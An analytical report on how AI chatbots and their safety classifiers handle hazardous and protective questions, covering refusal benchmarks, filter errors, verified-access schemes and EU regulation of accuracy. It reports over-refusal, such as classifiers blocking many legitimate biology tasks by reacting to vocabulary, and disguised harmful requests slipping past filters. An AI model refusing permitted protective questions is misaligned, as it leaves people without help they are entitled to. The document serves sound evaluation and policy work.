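Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a larger share of the protective questions than of the hazardous ones. The two sets may not be fully comparable, because the hazardous requests also cover subjects such as law and economics, which a model might be less likely to refuse. Still, a developer who looked only at the first column would think that Sonnet and Haiku had similar safeguards and miss that Haiku refused far fewer legitimate questions.

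Youden's J is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for legitimate ones. It is 1 (or 100 points) for a system that refuses every harmful request and no legitimate one, and 0 for a system that refuses both equally often. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used it on 141 requests for help with designing proteins, grouped in sets of three that set nearly the same task but differed in how risky the protein was. Across 19 models, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the riskiest requests.

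These researchers work for a company that uses AI in biology. Their measure, J, depends on a disputed judgement about which requests a model should refuse. A model scores higher for refusing the riskiest requests, but a scientist could have good reasons for making any of them. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) acknowledges that a refusal test has no single correct answer, because people's preferences range from open access to refusing all biology requests.

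### Why the filters make these mistakes

Developers commonly place a smaller AI system, called a classifier, in front of the main model to catch dangerous requests, and much of the refusing happens there. LatchBio found that GPT-5.5's classifier blocked 40% of legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%.

Among the systems LatchBio tested, those that refused more legitimate tasks also refused more tasks with a concealed hazard (correlation 0.91). Nearly all of them refused the legitimate tasks more often than the concealed-hazard tasks. LatchBio suspects that the filters react to vocabulary, since the legitimate tasks were full of words like "pathogen" and the concealed-hazard tasks were written to avoid them.

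SecureBio's results are more hopeful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous requests rose by almost 30% in three months, while its answers to harmless questions were unaffected. *BioTIER* (2026) concludes that more refusals of high-risk requests need not mean more over-refusal. This is compatible with the earlier finding if BioTIER's dangerous requests are easier to recognise. A filter that relies on vocabulary can improve much on undisguised requests and still fail on disguised ones. Undisguised requests matter more for hazard advice, because someone who needs help has no reason to disguise the question.

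Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 knowing that its safeguards would block many harmless biology questions. The company says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it first blocked almost all biology queries because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained the filter, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests.

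The company's reasoning depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that a share h of requests on some subject is harmful, that an answer would make the difference between failure and success for a share u of the people who make them, that a success does harm M, and that refusing a legitimate request does harm L. Refusing everyone is then better only if

h × u × M > (1 − h) × L.

If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the answer matters in one of those cases out of 100, M has to be about ten million times L to justify refusing. That could be true when M is an epidemic and L is an hour of a researcher's time. It is very unlikely to be true of a first aid question, where L may be a serious injury and u is close to zero, because knowing how to rinse an eye doesn't help a poisoner. A company could therefore reasonably refuse many requests about redesigning a virus but hardly any about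 being exposed to one.

### Refusing, or sending the question elsewhere

Refusal is the simplest remedy, and a developer can apply it to everyone at once, but determined people can switch to another model. SecureBio found that even the most cautious open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, refused less than half of the dangerous requests. SecureBio also estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones in capability. Refusal by one company may therefore delay misuse more than prevent it, while a householder who is refused is unlikely to install another model.

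When Anthropic's filter flags a question to Fable 5, another model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. If the filter is wrong, the user gets an answer from a model that is less capable in biology, which is still much better for the user than a refusal. Toxicology is one of the subjects that Anthropic still sends to Opus 5. After the update, everyday health questions should mostly reach Fable 5, but a detailed question about a poison might not. Anyone testing Fable 5 on hazard questions should therefore keep the product's filter on and record which model answered each question, since Opus 5 may have answered some of them.

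### Protective information without operational detail

A second remedy is to answer the safe part of a request. A chatbot can warn someone not to mix two products, tell them to leave the room, and say whom to call, without explaining how to produce or spread a harmful substance. That is enough for many household questions. The GPT-5.4 results in *SciHazard* suggest that such answers are possible even when the request is hostile. GPT-5.4 refused fewer than one in five hazardous requests, but its answers were the least harmful among the standard models. By contrast, o3 refused 82% and gave some of the most harmful answers when it did respond.

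Averaged over all requests, though, o3 still had a lower harm score than GPT-5.4 (0.60 against 1.44), because refusals count as zero. Partial answers are safer than refusals only if the model reliably leaves out the dangerous part. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 models often hedged but still helped with the riskiest requests. Such answers could be careful and protective, or dangerous with a caution added, and a test that counts only refusals can't distinguish them.

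Laboratory workers may need to know the conditions under which a reaction gets out of control so that they can avoid them, but a list of those conditions also describes how to cause an accident. An answer that left them out would be incomplete.

The marking can also discourage partial answers. In the version of BioTIER used in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a response that offers only general background or safer alternatives counts as a refusal. This rule is reasonable for measuring how much dangerous information a model reveals. But if a developer applied it to hazard questions, a reply that told someone how to get to safety could count as no help. Markers could avoid this by reporting "must-have" and "must-not-have" criteria separately.

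### Verified access for professionals

The third remedy is for models to answer some prompts for verified researchers but refuse them for the public. SecureBio recommends this for 149 of BioTIER's prompts, which concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. Anthropic has started a programme of this kind with the US government that lets vetted life scientists use Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with safeguards suited to professional research.

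Access is currently limited to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic says it wants to expand it. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user on OpenAI's forum objects that researchers at selected institutions may get useful tools while those in Brazil and elsewhere get blanket refusals. An outbreak could easily begin in a country whose scientists have not been verified.

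Verification also shows who someone is more reliably than what they intend. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* describes five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using Claude for potentially harmful work on viruses or toxins. The company didn't accuse them of planning weapons, but said all of them had tried to get around its restrictions. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, replied that many of the experiments, perhaps all, were basic biology. If experts disagree about a project after seeing a description of it, checking a scientist's employer won't show whether the work is dangerous.

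Verified access to hazard advice mainly helps laboratory staff and poison specialists, who can enrol before they need it. Householders can't do that, and a fire crew shouldn't have to log in to find out what is burning. Basic protective advice therefore has to be available to everyone, however access to other information is controlled.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, a tester has to count the people it wrongly turns away as well as the harmful requests it lets through. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 10,000 requests about dangerous substances, of which 100 are harmful.

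| | Helped | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate request | 9,405 | 495 |
| Harmful request | 20 | 80 |

Of the 10,000 requests the chatbot receives, 100 are harmful. It refuses 5% of the legitimate requests and helps with 20% of the harmful ones, so it makes the right choice in 9,485 cases, or about 95%. A chatbot that never refused would be right in 99% of cases, because so few requests are harmful. If accuracy were the only measure, the chatbot with no safeguards would score higher.

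Published tests usually have the opposite mix, which reverses the bias. Harmful requests make up 2,400 of the 3,000 questions in *SciHazard* and 398 of the 542 in BioTIER. If the testers had pooled the results, a chatbot that refused everything would have scored 80% on *SciHazard* and 73% on BioTIER. Reporting the two rates separately avoids both biases, because neither rate depends on the mix.

If a stricter filter halved the number of harmful requests that got help, from 20 to 10, but doubled the over-refusal rate to 10%, it would turn away another 495 people with legitimate questions. That might be a good trade for requests about altering a pathogen but a terrible one for questions about a splash in the eye, so each type of question needs its own table. Neither rate measures whether the help was useful. If 3% of the answers to the 9,405 legitimate requests were wrong, 282 people would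 get bad advice but still be counted as successes in the table.

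## Whether a reliability requirement could be written and enforced

The European Union already requires some AI systems to be accurate, but the law sets no maximum error rate, and it is unclear whether the requirement covers a general chatbot's advice about a spill. Courts can compensate people after an injury, which gives developers a reason to be careful but doesn't establish what level of reliability is enough. A regulator who wanted a definite standard for hazard advice would have to write one, and current test methods could support only parts of it.

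### The accuracy duty in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design "high-risk" systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state each system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Providers must also make their systems "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the systems interact with people.

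*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains no metrics or thresholds of acceptability. A provider could declare that its chatbot is 94% accurate on multiple-choice questions without saying whether the other 6% of its answers were trivial mistakes or deadly ones. An authority that objected would have to argue that 94% was not "appropriate", with no official figure to cite. The declaration is still useful because the authority can check whether it is true. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

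### Whether a general chatbot is covered

A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. Some medical devices qualify, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* confirms that they remain under the full high-risk rules after this year's amendments. Any other system can be high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a use on a fixed list, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency services.

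The list does not include hazard advice as such. The closest entry covers systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending help, or triage patients in emergency health care. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the list and give examples. The first three rows of the table come from those examples, and the last two apply the same text to hazard questions.

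| Tool | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Software that flags life-threatening emergency calls for a human call-taker | High-risk |
| Chatbot that rates the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service | High-risk |
| Software that transcribes emergency calls without rating them | Not high-risk |
| General chatbot that tells a parent whether to take a child to hospital | Unclear |
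| General chatbot that tells someone whether two cleaning products are safe to mix | Not a listed use |

It is unclear whether the fourth row covers a chatbot, because a message to one isn't an emergency call, but advice to go to hospital is a kind of triage. The first row matters for anyone who wants a specialist to make the final decision, because the Commission writes that human involvement doesn't change whether a use is on the list. A company therefore couldn't avoid the accuracy duty just by having a nurse confirm the software's rating.

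The draft also limits how far a provider can rely on disclaimers. If a company presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's marketing promoted it. For example, OpenAI's terms rule out diagnosis and treatment, but the company has also launched a health tool for the public.

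Taken literally, this could make many general chatbots high-risk because of uses unrelated to hazards, such as sorting job applications. It is uncertain whether the accuracy duty would then extend to their advice about bleach. The guidelines are not binding, and they were still a draft when the consultation closed on 23 July 2026, a date given in Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*

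Li, Yi and Chen (2025) took a narrower view of the Act in *Beyond Accuracy*, before the draft appeared. They write that accuracy is "neither required nor meaningfully regulated" when a general model advises on health queries. They say the duty applies only to the listed uses, which overlooks medical devices. They also criticise the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, whose list of systemic risks includes the design of chemical weapons but not hallucination (false or misleading output that a model presents with confidence). A developer following the Code must therefore consider whether its model's chemistry answers could help an attacker, but apparently doesn't have to consider whether mistakes in those answers could injure someone at home.

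None of the high-risk duties apply yet. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the revised dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Until the duties apply, chatbots have to disclose that they are AI, but disclosure doesn't make their answers safer.

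### Standards for one kind of advice

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard this October, and it covers a provider's process for managing quality. The rest are still in development.

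Even when they arrive, general standards are unlikely to set an error rate that suits hazard advice. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that they can't, because the tolerable rate depends on the use. A miss rate that is acceptable for moderating online content would be unacceptable for supporting a medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the families of tests and the records that providers must keep, and that a "profile" for each sector add thresholds. Their example profile for clinical triage sets separate minimums for the shares of urgent and non-urgent cases that the system must identify correctly, and requires its confidence to be calibrated across groups of patients.

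Tamponi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what "robust" means. Robustness can be tested only once the tester specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes in the input it should withstand. For hazard advice, a testable requirement is that the first action recommended to the user should stay the same, or at least stay safe, despite changes such as misspelt product names, a missing age, a second language or a frightened tone.

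However, a profile for hazard advice would need a body responsible for it. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a sector's regulator and a digital regulator may each assume that the other is responsible. The risk is greater for hazard advice because household products, workplace safety and medicine usually have separate regulators, while one chatbot answers questions about all three.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

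In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a duty that would apply directly to general chatbots. It targets "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident output that contains factual errors, misleading references or bias. They consider subtle mistakes, which both experts and non-experts can believe, more dangerous than obvious fabrications.

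They argue that the law has a gap. EU rules on harmful speech cover particular injuries, such as defamation or discrimination, and a subtly wrong answer often fits none of them. Legal duties to tell the truth mostly bind certain professions, sectors and state institutions, and rarely private companies. Voluntary fixes help but are not enough. In a University of Oxford (2024) summary, Wachter says that current incentives favour limiting developers' liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful.

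"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" proposes filling the gap in existing law by requiring providers of general-purpose models, and of products built on them, to minimise careless speech, meaning plausible, confident answers that contain errors. The most promising precedent it identifies is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, which Google's software had generated much as a chatbot generates an answer.

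Unlike a ban on negligent falsehoods, this duty might cover hazard advice that is true but leaves out a warning, because Wachter and colleagues count oversimplification among the faults of careless speech. The duty may also be easier to apply to hazards than to most subjects. Wachter and colleagues observe that removing every error would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of truth, which doesn't exist for history or politics. For common household chemicals, official guides and poison centres' records provide a good part of one.

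But the duty is meant to prevent slow, cumulative damage to science, education and public knowledge. It would require developers to improve truthfulness without setting a limit on dangerous answers. Wachter and colleagues also want models to draw on plural and representative sources, which is sensible for a contested question, but someone in a room full of fumes needs one instruction.

Li and colleagues object that pursuing accuracy can do harm, because people check a system less as it becomes more accurate. Pressure to be accurate may also push developers towards bland, low-risk answers. Both effects are plausible for hazard advice, and the rush of needless calls to French poison centres may be an example of the second. These are reasons to measure reliance and over-referral alongside accuracy. Li and colleagues would probably agree, since they want to supplement accuracy requirements rather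 than abolish them.

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people have errors corrected. This helps someone a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime, but a false statement about drain cleaner isn't personal data. The rule could matter if a chatbot stored a user's allergy or a child's weight incorrectly and based its advice on that. Even then, Li and colleagues note, the right to correction depends on someone being able to locate the error, which is hard when a model generates each answer afresh.

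### What courts can do after an injury

Even without a specific rule, an injured person can sue. To win a negligence claim, they generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a discount after flying. That case was easy because the passenger had a record of the conversation and had lost a definite sum. The man with bromism had no record of his conversation, and a company could argue that his own plan caused the poisoning. A Florida lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a man, but this had not been proven when CBS News reported it.

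Negligence does contain a rough standard of reliability. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that an extra safety check costs one cent per answer and would prevent injuries that each cost $500,000. Leaving it out is negligent if the check would prevent more than one injury in 50 million answers. But if the check also sends one user in a hundred to make a needless call that wastes $20 of everyone's time, it costs 21 cents per answer, and the threshold rises to about one injury in 2.4 million. The formula therefore allows for both severity and over-referral. Courts seldom have the figures to use it this way, and they apply it to one injury at a time, after the event.

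Product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and it is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. It is less certain that bad advice makes software defective. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that an inaccurate health tip did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The tip had said "hours" instead of "minutes", and a reader who followed it injured their skin. A chatbot developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are the same kind of information. An injured user could reply that the software's purpose is to produce answers, so software that produces dangerous ones doesn't work properly.

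### An illustrative requirement

A regulator could set a standard in advance instead of waiting for such cases. The draft below is for a product available to the public. Its numbers are invented, and a public authority would have to choose the real ones before any testing, as Levy and Perl recommend.

1. Scope: The requirement applies to any AI product that answers hazard questions from the public, even if its terms of service exclude them.
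2. Intended users: The provider must assume that the user is a householder who cannot check the answer, unless the product is available only to trained staff.
3. Severity classes: A question is grave if acting on a wrong answer could kill or permanently injure someone, serious if it could lead to medical treatment, and minor otherwise. Assessors class each question by the worst situation that could plausibly have prompted it.
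4. Tolerable failure rates: The provider must show, with 95% confidence, that unsafe answers occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 grave questions, 1 in 1,000 serious ones and 1 in 100 minor ones. Omissions count as failures. No more than 5% of minor questions may end in a refusal or a needless referral.
5. Expert comparator: Poison specialists or safety officers, with their usual reference works, answer a sample of the same questions. The provider publishes their failure rate beside the system's.
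6. Evidence: Assessors independent of the provider mark a random sample of real questions, put to the product in the form the public gets. The provider lists the kinds of hazard that the test did not cover.
7. Updates: After any change to the model, its instructions, its filters or its search tools, the provider repeats a fixed set of secret questions, and specialists read every answer whose advice has changed. A rule written beforehand determines when the provider must repeat the full test.
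8. Incidents: The provider keeps records of hazard conversations for a set period and reports any credible case of death or serious injury to the authority within three days. Hospitals and poison centres can report cases too.

The 5% limit in the fourth clause stops a product from passing by sending everyone to a poison centre. The second clause stops a provider from excusing an omission by arguing that a chemist would have known the missing fact.

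### Which clauses would work now

A regulator could apply the clauses on users, updates and incidents almost immediately. Bisconti and Galisai describe suitable records, which would include the input, the output, the model version and any documents or tools the model used. Doctors treating a poisoned patient could use such a record to find out what the chatbot had told the patient. Keeping these records would require a privacy rule, since the conversations may concern illegal drugs or self-harm.

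The scope clause is difficult to apply because some hazard questions, like the one about replacing chloride, are hard to recognise. Assessors would have to read a sample of the conversations the provider classed as harmless and count the hazard questions in them.

Assessors could feasibly measure the failure rates for minor and serious questions, but measuring the rate for grave questions would take about 1,000 hours of marking. Repeating that every month would occupy about seven full-time specialists, which a large developer could afford and a small one might not. The main obstacle is that the assessors would also need 30,000 grave questions that differed enough to count separately, each with a reference answer that specialists trusted. No published test comes close to that. Until one exists, the regulator could set a weaker limit for grave questions and require a separate safeguard, such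 as automatically displaying the emergency number.

The draft only requires the provider to publish the experts' failure rate, because making the system match it would be impractical for rare errors. Suppose that the system and the specialists really have the same failure rate p, and that the provider must show the system's rate is not more than d higher. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, each side has to answer about

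n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

questions. If p and d are both 1%, n is about 1,200, and the specialists need some 220 hours at 10.8 minutes per question. If both are 0.1%, n is about 12,300. At 1 in 10,000 it is over 120,000, which would take the specialists more than 22,000 hours.

Publishing the experts' rate would still show how demanding the fixed limits were. If specialists gave unsafe answers to 1% of serious questions, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would require the chatbot to give them a tenth as often. The authority would at least know that it was holding chatbots to a stricter standard than experts. British ministers face a similar choice in deciding how much safer self-driving cars must be than a careful and competent human driver, if at all.

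The draft sets no limit on how often users come to harm. A trial with volunteers can show whether a chatbot halves a common mistake, but not whether fewer than one user in 1,000 acts dangerously. A regulator could require such a trial before a major release, and publication of its results, without setting a pass mark.

### Rules about process

These difficulties are the main argument for process-based rules, which state what a company must do without setting an error rate. The Code of Practice has such rules. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people assigned these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

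An inspector can already check many process rules without a toxicologist, such as whether a named person is responsible for hazard advice, whether that person can delay a release, and whether the company investigated last month's complaints. Process rules also stay useful longer than a test that new models may soon outgrow, and they give a company less reason to refuse difficult questions just to improve its score. When nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm, which is also a process rule.

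A company can follow every required step and still release a chatbot that tells a poisoned person to stay at home. Engineers who studied aircraft software found that a good development method was weak evidence of very low failure rates, and AI developers have less experience of which methods work. Companies may also do more paperwork and less testing if inspectors reward whatever is easiest to file.

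A regulator can choose between limits on outcomes and rules about process according to the severity of the question. Limits on outcomes are practical for minor and serious questions, where testers can measure the failure rate. For grave questions, the regulator could begin with process rules and require every provider to run the same tests and publish the results. After a year or two, it could set the first binding limit based on the failure rate that the best products achieved in those tests.
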